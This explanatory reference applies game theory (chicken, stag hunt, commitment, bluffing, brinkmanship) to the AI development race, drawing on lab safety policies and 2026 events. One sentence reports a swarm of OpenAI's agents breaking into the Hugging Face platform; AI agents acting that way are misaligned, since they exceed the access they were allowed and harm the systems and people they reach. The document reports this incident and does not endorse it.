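The contest to commit is itself a game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each side commits about 69% of the time. Both sides race in about 49% of cases, up from 21% when neither can commit. The chance of catastrophe rises from 7.2% to 11.4%, and each side's average payoff falls from −0.33 to −0.60. The power to commit helps a side that has it alone, but in this example it harms both sides when both have it.

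AI competition has no obvious starting point, so rivals could well commit themselves at the same time. Companies and governments have been expanding their efforts alongside one another for years, and it would be hard to name a date by which one had committed itself and its rivals had not.

### Spending, investors and national strategies

The money a company has spent on huge data centres is gone whether it races or yields, so the spending affects its choice only if the equipment would be worth much less after a slowdown. Early investment can work as a commitment, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and Jean Tirole on firms that use capital this way to deter rivals.

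Computers that train new models can also serve customers or run safety research, so a developer can slow down without leaving them idle. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring takes about 20% of compute overhead.

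Debt would probably commit a company to racing more firmly than past spending would. The company must pay interest whatever it decides, and if it could repay its lenders only by selling more powerful models, it would risk default by slowing down.

Shareholders could impose a similar penalty by selling their shares or replacing the management. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company's value reached $2 trillion that day. Less than two weeks later, chief executive Dario Amodei announced the six-week training delay and acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The new shareholders may have made restraint more expensive, but they didn't prevent a short delay, and a much longer one would be a harder test of their tolerance. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its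 directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns.

A national strategy is easier to abandon than a debt. A government that calls victory imperative, as the White House did in its AI Action Plan, announces a goal but keeps all its options. The same White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Tough language may still change what a rival believes, even when it doesn't bind the government that uses it.

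Amodei's position has a similar exception. He writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A rival that believed him would know that he could still yield.

By Schelling's logic, a lack of legal power might commit a government to racing more firmly than any strategy could. If it had no legal means of stopping its developers, it couldn't yield even if it wanted to, and a foreign rival would have to plan for that. The commitment would last only until the legislature granted that power. The government could then also overrule any commitment made by a company under its authority.

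### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they need. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

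- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. But the clause is a weak commitment to race. The word "may" leaves OpenAI free to do nothing, and a rival doesn't trigger the clause by training a dangerous system without releasing it.

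The condition about overall risk weakens it further. If overall risk depends only on the least restricted system, as in Polborn's model, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to a rival's level and still meet the condition. If every developer adds its own risk, as in the chicken example, loosening safeguards raises the total, so OpenAI normally couldn't do it and still meet the condition. OpenAI has therefore reserved the right to follow a reckless rival mainly in situations that aren't games of chicken.

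In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model called Astra as critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was by then already rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. A company that can rewrite its policy will struggle to convince a rival that the policy leaves it no choice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism concerns safety, but it applies equally to any threat to race.

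In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This was a commitment to yield regardless of what rivals did.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. One example was security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had described as "currently not possible". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments hadn't seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

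Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. An appendix to the version that took effect in July 2026 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

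| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
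| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against careless competitors, the situation the chicken model describes. Anthropic has not promised either to race or to stop in that case, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations the table doesn't list.

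The change in February therefore removed Anthropic's commitment to yield without committing it to race. In chicken, that could still help Anthropic. A rival that knows Anthropic will stop can press on without risking a crash, so making Anthropic's choice harder to predict gives the rival a reason to hold back.

But Anthropic's reasoning is closer to that of a stag hunt player. It promises to be careful if all its competitors are, and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the earlier notation, this suggests that R is above T and P is above S. This ranks the outcomes by the world's safety, though, and Anthropic's commercial interests may favor a different order.

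Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival may get no advance warning. Between September 2023 and July 2026, the company issued nine versions. Most of the changes were small, but one version removed the pledge to pause.

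### Pausing, restarting and hiding

The drivers in Chicken have only seconds to act, so one who throws the steering wheel out of the window cannot get it back before the cars meet. AI development takes much longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

Suppose that A announces in January that it will race, and B is still racing in June. If the game is chicken, A would now gain by stopping. B knew this in January, so it had a reason to ignore the announcement and try to outlast A. A commitment works only if it holds at every date until the race is over. It should be most convincing near the end, when there is little time left to reverse it. If both sides have committed themselves, being able to reverse course also gives them a chance to avoid the crash.

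Secrecy also weakens a commitment to race, because a rival won't yield to a commitment it can't see. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders don't know exactly how far ahead a developer is. A developer that wants to discourage a rival has to reveal some of its progress, which may help the rival catch up. A developer that is secretly breaking an agreement to slow down wants to hide its progress.

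In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden capabilities, new work becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and danger, only after a fixed lag, L. Two firms keeping pace with safety research both move at its speed, g, where full speed is 1. If one secretly switches to full speed, it builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can't close the gap while the cheater stays at full speed, because neither firm can go faster.

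A longer lag before the rival notices makes cheating more profitable. This example uses the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, keeping to the agreement is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3, and 0.410 if the lag is 1.

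In this example, restraint holds if the lag is at most about 0.61. A lag of that length gives the cheater a hidden lead that raises its later profits by about 36%, compared with a race both firms start together. The next table shows how this maximum lag depends on the hazard.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
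| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

In the middle rows, only the threat of a race keeps the firms to their agreement, so the agreement depends on how soon a cheater would face one. In the last row, the danger alone keeps each firm to the safe pace, however long a rival could hide its cheating.

These results don't apply to chicken, where the victim of cheating does better to keep yielding. A cheater in chicken might even want its rival to find out early, because the rival would then be more likely to stay out of the race.

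Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could do this, and name METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has chosen to publish its models' progress on perplexity, which it describes as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, said the company's pause in September 2026 had shown how hard it is to take precautions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. More openness would help with this problem. It would also make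 a commitment to race easier to see, which could discourage a rival in chicken but provoke one in a stag hunt.

### Committing to restraint

A developer can also commit to stopping, no matter what its rival does. In the chicken example, the rival then races and gets 0.20, while the developer that committed gets −0.72.

The promise may still lower the risk of catastrophe. If both sides would otherwise have raced, the risk falls from 15.4% to 8%. But if they would otherwise have chosen at random, as in the mixed equilibrium, the risk rises slightly, from 7.2% to 8%, because the promise removes the chance that neither side races.

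In a stag hunt, such as the RAND example with a catastrophe cost of 30, the rival does better to answer restraint with restraint. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, where the catastrophe cost is 10, the rival accelerates and gets a payoff of 66, while the country that promised restraint gets 34. A government that doesn't know how its rival sees the danger therefore risks the second outcome if it promises restraint unconditionally.

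A conditional promise reduces the risk. Suppose A can commit itself to copying B, yielding if B yields and racing if B races. B must then choose between mutual restraint and mutual racing, and it prefers mutual restraint in chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The difficulty is convincing B that A will keep its promise.

In a stag hunt, a player only has to explain its preferences, because it is in its own interest to be careful if its competitor is careful and to race if its competitor is careless. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player would want to carry out the threat to race but not keep the promise to be careful. In chicken, a player would want to do neither, so it needs something that binds it to both. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's contains both the promise and the threat. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors but doesn't threaten to race against careless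 ones. OpenAI says that it may loosen its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, but the clause includes no offer to tighten them if a competitor shows restraint.

There is some evidence that developers copy each other's restraint when it requires little sacrifice. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so this doesn't show that rivals would pause if one developer did.

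Amodei attributes some of this copying to competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. If he is right, restraint can change a rival's payoffs as well as its expectations. In the chicken example, racing alone is worth only 0.20 more than mutual restraint, so a careless developer would lose its reason to race if carelessness reduced its payoff by more than a fifth of the value of a safe win. Losing a few recruits is unlikely to cause a loss that large.

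Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks those practices are still far from adequate.

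A developer or state can make a small promise to learn how a rival will respond without risking much. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News. If its competitors adopt their own waiting periods, that would be modest evidence that the developers are in a stag hunt. If competitors use the two weeks to catch up, the game is more likely to be chicken or a prisoner's dilemma.

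## Whether it pays to appear willing to risk catastrophe

A side that can't commit itself to racing can still try to change what its rival believes. In chicken, the rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other side is to race, which depends on how much it thinks that side fears a crash. Neither side can observe the other's fear directly, so each has a reason to hide its own.

### What a rival has to believe

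In the earlier chicken example, a side gets 0.20 for racing alone, −0.72 for yielding alone and −0.96 if both race, so yielding is its best choice once it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to race.

Suppose some sides are fearless, meaning they would race whatever their rival did. If B thinks A is more than 46% likely to be fearless, B yields. A then gets 0.20, even if A is frightened.

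Talk alone rarely convinces the other side that one is fearless. Suppose B initially puts the chance that A is fearless at 20%. Fearless sides always say they will take the risk, and frightened sides say so a quarter of the time. When B hears A say it, B should raise its estimate to 50% and yield. But then every frightened side would gain by saying it too, and once they all do, hearing it leaves B's estimate at 20%.

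If two frightened sides both managed to look fearless, each would expect the other to race and both would yield, which would be a good outcome. But looking fearless usually involves continuing to race, and each side may keep going because it expects the other to be convinced and yield at any moment. If neither yields, the chance of catastrophe is about 15.4%, compared with 8% if one does.

A slow race makes bluffing harder. If B can keep going long enough to see whether A gives in, and can still yield for the same −0.72 afterwards, B loses nothing by testing A. If B must decide only once, and a frightened A would give in when B held out, B should hold out unless it thinks the chance that A is fearless is above about 79%. These calculations are original to this reference and ignore any danger that builds up during the test.

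### Fearless, unconvinced or pretending

A side can look fearless for different reasons. It may mind a catastrophe less than its rival does, think one less likely, or be pretending. Or the people who control it, such as voters or shareholders, may fear a catastrophe but put someone in charge who doesn't.

The table shows how each case changes the earlier example. Catastrophe is worth −9 except in the second row, where it is worth −4.

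| Side | Expects from racing alone | Expects from yielding alone | Expects from a mutual race | If its rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frightened** | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.96 | Yields |
| **Minds catastrophe less** | 0.60 | −0.32 | −0.19 | Races |
| **Thinks each racer's risk is 4%, not 8%** | 0.60 | −0.36 | −0.24 | Races |
| **Pretends to be fearless** | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.96 | Yields, if it still can |
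| **Frightened owners with a fearless leader** | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.96 | The leader races |

The second and third sides behave alike, but if the true risk is 8%, the side that believes it is 4% is mistaken. That side thinks its expected payoff from a mutual race is −0.24, when it is really −0.96. Better evidence about the danger could change its mind, whereas the side that minds catastrophe less may already accept the 8% figure.

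Putting a fearless leader in charge works like the commitments in the previous section, and is just as dangerous if both sides do it. It works only while the owners can't easily remove the leader. In Polborn's model, where the most eager competitor sets everyone's level of caution, appointing such a leader would make the rival less careful too.

A rival can't tell how much a side fears catastrophe from the money it spends on looking determined. Suppose the rival races against any side it thinks is frightened. A frightened side then gains 0.92 from looking fearless, because it gets 0.20 instead of −0.72. A less frightened side gains only 0.79, because it would race even if the rival thought it was frightened, and so gets 0.60 instead of −0.19. The frightened side would therefore pay more to look fearless than the less frightened side would.

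A signal can distinguish a fearless side from a frightened one only if it hurts the frightened side more, and running a real risk of catastrophe does. With these numbers, a fearless side would have to run an extra risk of at least 10% before a frightened side would refuse to copy it, and it would accept up to about 17%. Even the 10% is more than the 8% risk that one racer creates.

### The madman theory

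Strategists studied this problem for nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a public lecture that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave on 10 March 1959, describes a game in which a victim resists or complies, and a threatener then accepts the answer or punishes it. Punishing also hurts the threatener, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He said Hitler used the last of these, and that Hitler was in fact irrational.

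According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019), a second lecture that month, "The Political Uses of Madness", described two kinds of useful madness. The first is unpredictability, which makes the victim think the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The second is acting consistently on payoffs or expectations that the victim would not have thought anyone held. A leader who sincerely thinks that AI is safe, or that victory is worth any risk, fits the second kind.

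In a nuclear crisis, a 1% chance that a threat will be carried out can be enough to make a rival give in, because war would be so much worse than giving in. A 1% chance of racing would achieve little in the AI example, where the payoff from a mutual race is only 0.24 lower than the payoff from yielding alone. The difference would have to be almost 20 for that chance to make a rival yield. An AI developer that wants to win by looking reckless therefore has to be much more convincing than Ellsberg's blackmailer.

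Ellsberg told McManus by email that he had meant to warn about how America's enemies might behave, not to advise American leaders. But the idea is now associated mainly with President Richard Nixon. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, wrote in a 1978 memoir that Nixon called it the "Madman Theory" and wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Nixon later repudiated the theory, which entered the historical record through Haldeman's book and not through policy papers, according to The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*. However, there is some support from the time in a 1972 record published by the National Security Archive, in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained that the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'".

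In October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness for nearly three weeks. Burr and Kimball (2002) use declassified documents to describe the operation in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over eastern Alaska, and warships manoeuvred in several seas. Nixon apparently hoped to worry the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to be more cooperative at the Paris peace talks. The White House hid the alert's purpose even from the commanders who carried it out, and wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without being alarmed.

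Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert probably failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that Moscow showed no concern, and suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence than Nixon thought, or may not have noticed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the Soviet navy had seen American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, so the Soviets noticed at least part of the alert. Even State Department historians with access to the full classified record could not explain it definitively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Soviet officials had much less information, so they could hardly have been sure what Nixon meant by it.

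The planning also shows how hard it is to imitate recklessness safely. Pentagon planners considered more reconnaissance flights around the edge of the Soviet Union but decided against them because of the risk of incidents. A leader who didn't fear disaster would have had less reason to reject the flights. A leader who did fear disaster could order the alert fairly safely, so the Soviets could learn little from it about whether Nixon was afraid.

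### Whether a reputation for madness helps

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020), a correction to an earlier statistical article, gives the fullest numbers on how leaders with a reputation for madness fare. McManus grades leaders by how often sources describe them as mad. She uses 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of states to examine whether the first state starts a military dispute with the second, and 759 disputes to examine whether the target responds with military threats or action of its own.

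The table applies her estimates to a pair of states with the average rate of disputes, and to a dispute with the average rate of resistance.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that the other state starts a dispute that year | Chance that a target resists when this leader starts a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
| Strong | 6.0% | 59% |

Other states start more conflicts with leaders who have a strong reputation for madness, and resist them more often. The difference between the 35% and 42% figures is not statistically significant. But McManus finds that a slight reputation for madness helps a leader whose country has less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

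Of the two strong results, the first is better supported. It holds up in almost every check McManus runs, although Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence it most. The second depends on only about 14 disputes started by leaders with strong reputations. When McManus keeps only the disputes in which the initiator wanted to change the status quo, its estimate turns negative and becomes very uncertain. Both results could also partly reflect what these leaders did to earn their reputations.

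Her explanation is that people who fear a madman's threats also doubt his promises of peace. A state that gives in to him may only make him stronger for his next demand, so it has more reason to resist.

This matters for AI because a side that yields hands its rival a powerful technology. A government that looks reckless may convince its rival that it will race, but also that it would treat a defeated rival badly. If the rival comes to think that the harm from losing would be more than about half the benefit of winning, the earlier example becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the rival races anyway.

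In her earlier article, McManus suggests that leaders can get round this by seeming extreme about a single issue and ordinary about everything else. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. His opponents at first thought he was fanatical only about uniting Germans in one country, so they could hope that he would stop once he had done it. She contrasts him with Saddam Hussein, whose opponents thought he was extreme about everything, and Muammar al-Qaddafi, whose opponents thought he was generally irrational. She warns that other factors affected these outcomes. Britain and France were also wrong about where Hitler would stop. A state would find it difficult to give the same reassurance about AI, because it could use a lead in general-purpose technology in almost any dispute.

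Survey experiments give the madman theory somewhat more support. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, reports five in which looking mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. Looking mad similarly hurts a company if its staff or customers dislike recklessness. Survey respondents aren't heads of government, though, and they know that no war will follow from their answers.

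A side might instead build a reputation for resolve by standing firm each time someone challenges it. *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that observers judge resolve partly by past behaviour, even when they don't mention it in their discussions. Another article in the same publication objects that the main statistical evidence for this view, from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, measures whether a state won or lost its last dispute, not whether anyone thought it was willing to risk war.

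Standing firm can also wear a country out. The dissertation *Dovish Reputation Theory* combines survey experiments on the public and British members of Parliament with dispute data and case studies. It finds that a previous conflict can reduce a state's future resolve, and argues that foreign governments can see this war-weariness. A developer that kept racing after several accidents might face the same problem if each accident made its staff and the public less willing to tolerate another.

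### What officials have said about AI

Senior American officials have publicly put speed ahead of caution several times. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The White House released its plan to win the race that July. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called Dario Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to an opinion article in Mint. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he argued the United States must not lose its lead over China.

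Trump doesn't say in any of these remarks that America would accept a catastrophe. Calling the warnings a conspiracy suggests that he thinks the danger is small, or wants others to think he does. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about the difference between winning and losing. If Trump believes both, he has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma player and isn't bluffing. A Chinese leader who took him at his word would expect the United States to race whatever China did.

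Trump has praised unpredictability in foreign policy since at least 2016, and Latham (2026) writes that the White House seems to treat erratic behaviour, such as repeatedly imposing and withdrawing tariffs, as a strategic asset. On AI, however, Vance and Trump publicly gave much the same answer nineteen months apart, which is closer to Ellsberg's second kind of madness than to his first.

China probably wasn't the main audience for Vance's and Trump's remarks. Nixon hid his alert from Americans while trying to let Moscow see it, and he sent his warnings through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador. Vance, by contrast, spoke at a public summit hosted by an ally, and Trump was answering proposals from American executives. Trump also had domestic reasons to reassure people. According to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations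 interview published on 15 September 2026, AI investment may account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, and AI shares fell after the executives called for restraint.

Words meant for voters and investors can also affect a rival. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes an experiment that randomly varied a leader's past choices at home and abroad, then asked people how likely the leader was to stand firm in an international crisis. Several of the domestic choices changed their answers. A president who overrides his country's leading AI companies to keep development fast might look determined to Beijing, whatever his reasons.

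China's public reply gives little sign that it was intimidated. Mint reports that Beijing warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. China could have said this whether it was preparing to yield, preparing to race or hoping for an agreement.

### Reasons to look careful

The heads of the leading American developers said nearly the opposite of what Trump did. Amodei published his proposal in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed it. If these companies were playing chicken and cared only about one another's reactions, this would be a mistake, because a player that admits fear encourages its rivals to race.

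However, appearing reckless could hurt an AI company's standing with customers, employees and regulators. A business that lets AI agents work on its computers would prefer a supplier whose agents stay within their limits, especially after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Some of the loudest warnings came from AI companies' own researchers, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, so an executive who dismissed the danger could lose staff. A company that regulators think is careful may also have more influence over the rules.

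Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, more cynically described the calls for safety as "tactical market strategies" rather than "genuine altruistic gestures", according to Mint. Small developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) would find it harder to afford external audits and compliance with complicated rules. Mint also argues that dramatic hints of power help to support high valuations, since a system that could end the world must also be capable enough to be very valuable.

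The market's reaction fits poorly with the claim about valuations. AI shares fell when the executives called for restraint, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time, so the immediate losses fell on other companies' shareholders. The fall also doesn't show whether the companies wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals, because such rules could benefit them years later.

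A safety warning could be a move in chicken. A player wants its rival to be afraid, so it would ideally say that AI is very dangerous in the rival's hands but under control in its own. Amodei's message only partly fits. He says the danger applies to his own company's systems too, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and argues that slowing down by more than the American lead would threaten national security.

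China can infer from that limit how much restraint to expect. According to Mint, a Mozilla report puts the gap between the best American proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, at 4.4 months. If Chinese leaders believe both Amodei and that estimate, they should expect American companies to slow down for a few months at most.

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That would explain why they talk openly about their fears, since looking frightened is a disadvantage mainly in chicken.

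### Telling a bluff from disbelief

A bluffer and someone who sincerely doubts the danger may say the same things, so their actions are better evidence. A bluffer has much more reason than a sincere doubter to spend money on protection against a loss of control, as long as the rival doesn't find out. If a government that dismissed the warnings was quietly planning how to shut down a runaway system, or keeping its most capable models out of critical networks, bluffing would be the better explanation. The White House's hotline with China for AI incidents suggests some concern, but a government could want one for accidents far short of a catastrophe.

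A side's reaction to new evidence can also help distinguish doubt from bluffing. After a serious accident, a doubter should raise its estimate of the risk and become more cautious. A bluffer already believed in the risk and might deliberately carry on, because stopping would reveal the bluff. But a leader who minds catastrophe less would also carry on, and a bluffer might use the accident as an excuse to stop without losing face. It therefore helps to know whether the side changed its private forecasts or only its public position.

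Someone who is speaking mainly to voters or investors should change their message when those audiences change their views. If an official's remarks about AI follow share prices and opinion polls, and don't become tougher before negotiations with China, then China probably isn't the intended audience. Internal records would show who the audience was in many cases, but rivals seldom see them in time. The main file on Nixon's alert, for example, stayed classified until 2002.

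The clearest way for a rival to tell whether the other side doubts the danger or is bluffing is to keep racing. A bluffer will give way if it still can, while a doubter will continue. But if the doubt is real, this test nearly doubles the risk of catastrophe for as long as both sides race.

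## Whether AI rivals can bargain by raising a shared risk

A government that can't irrevocably commit to racing or convince its rival that it is fearless may still be able to pressure the rival by making the situation more dangerous for both, a tactic called brinkmanship. Nuclear strategists worked out its logic because the more obvious threat, to destroy a country that could destroy one's own in return, was hard to believe.

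### Threats that leave something to chance

In the 1950s and early 1960s, strategists expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would each be able to launch a devastating nuclear attack even after suffering one. Either state could threaten to start a nuclear war over a dispute, but carrying out the threat if the other refused to give in would be suicidal. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this a credibility problem and asks why the two threats don't cancel each other out. A developer that threatened to release an uncontrollable AI system unless its rival stopped work would face the same problem, because it would be among the victims.

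Schelling (1980), in a reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes threatening a chance of disaster instead of disaster itself. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling's ideal device is a black box containing a roulette wheel that has a small, known chance each day of starting a war. Its owner sets it running and shows the enemy that nobody can stop it until the enemy complies. The enemy can believe the threat because the owner never has to decide to start a war.

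The danger has to be real. To raise it, a government has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can keep the conflict under control. It can't just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

Schelling thought it was harder to make an opponent stop doing something than to deter it from starting. Demanding that a rival stop racing to build AI is the harder task. The pressure usually has to begin at once and continue until the opponent complies. Certain disaster can't serve as that pressure, because it would arrive before the opponent could respond, but a small risk gives the opponent time to comply. A small risk also limits the danger if one side has misjudged the other. If the threat is a one-in-twenty chance of war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive.

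### Critical risk

Suppose winning is worth 1, yielding 0 and disaster −9. If a side accepts a risk r of disaster and is sure to win otherwise, its expected payoff is (1 − r) × 1 − 9r = 1 − 10r. This is better than yielding when r is below 10%. That threshold is the side's critical risk, the chance of disaster above which it would rather yield than hold out.

Powell calls the same quantity "resolve" and gives a general formula for it:

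critical risk = (w + s)/(w + d),

where w is the value of winning, s is the cost of submitting and d is the cost of disaster. If submitting is as bad as winning is good (s = 1), the critical risk in the example doubles to 20%. If disaster is worth −99 and submitting costs nothing, it falls to 1%.

In an AI race, some danger remains after one side yields, but it doesn't change the critical risk if it is the same whichever side wins. Suppose the winner then faces an 8% chance of losing control. Winning is now worth 0.20 and yielding −0.72, as in the earlier chicken example, and the formula gives (0.20 + 0.72)/(0.20 + 9), which is again 10%. A side could therefore accept a 10% risk during the contest and another 8% after it, or about 17% in total. This calculation and the next are original to this reference.

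The critical risk is an upper limit on the risk worth accepting, because it assumes that holding out guarantees victory. Holding out usually only improves the odds. With the simpler payoffs of 1, 0 and −9, a step that adds a 1% risk is worth taking only if it makes the rival at least 9% likely to give way.

Suppose a side thinks at every such step that its rival is 10% likely to yield, and so keeps going. If it is right, the total chance of disaster is about 9%. If the rival does not intend to yield and the side keeps going for the same reason, the total reaches about 18% after twenty steps. A side that has survived nineteen steps needs to consider only the next 1% risk, so it can end up running a much larger total risk than it would have accepted at the start.

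### Why the more resolute side need not win

If both sides knew which had the higher critical risk, there would be no crisis. The less resolute side would know that its rival could always go further, so it would give in at once instead of running a risk and giving in later. In Powell's model, crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

The risk then rises as long as neither side gives in, and each side decides how high it will let the risk go. Powell compares this to an auction in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid. If A would accept a risk of up to 4% and B would accept only 2.5%, B gives in at 2.5%. A wins if disaster hasn't already happened, but both have run the 2.5% risk.

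States in this model stop well short of their critical risk. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%, because a higher risk would make the rival only somewhat more likely to back down.

How long a side holds out depends on its resolve and on what each side believes about the other. A side holds out longer if its rival thinks it is tough, and gives in sooner if it thinks the rival is tough. A side with a slightly lower critical risk can therefore outlast a more resolute rival that looks weak. Leaders hope to gain this advantage from a reputation for madness.

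Powell's earlier models produce stranger results. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) finds that some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) finds that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and can lower its expected payoff.

Powell developed these models further in a 1990 book, and a blog review of it by sandipksingh88 (2011) explains one way a resolute side can lose. A state challenges a defender that it strongly believes to be resolute. The defender reasons that only a very resolute state would dare to challenge it, and may back down even though it is resolute too. This encourages weaker states to bluff. Once every state issues challenges, the defender learns nothing from a challenge and stands firm. The reviewer also points out that the basic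 model allows only two types of player on each side and at most three periods, so it is hard to tell which results would hold in a richer model.

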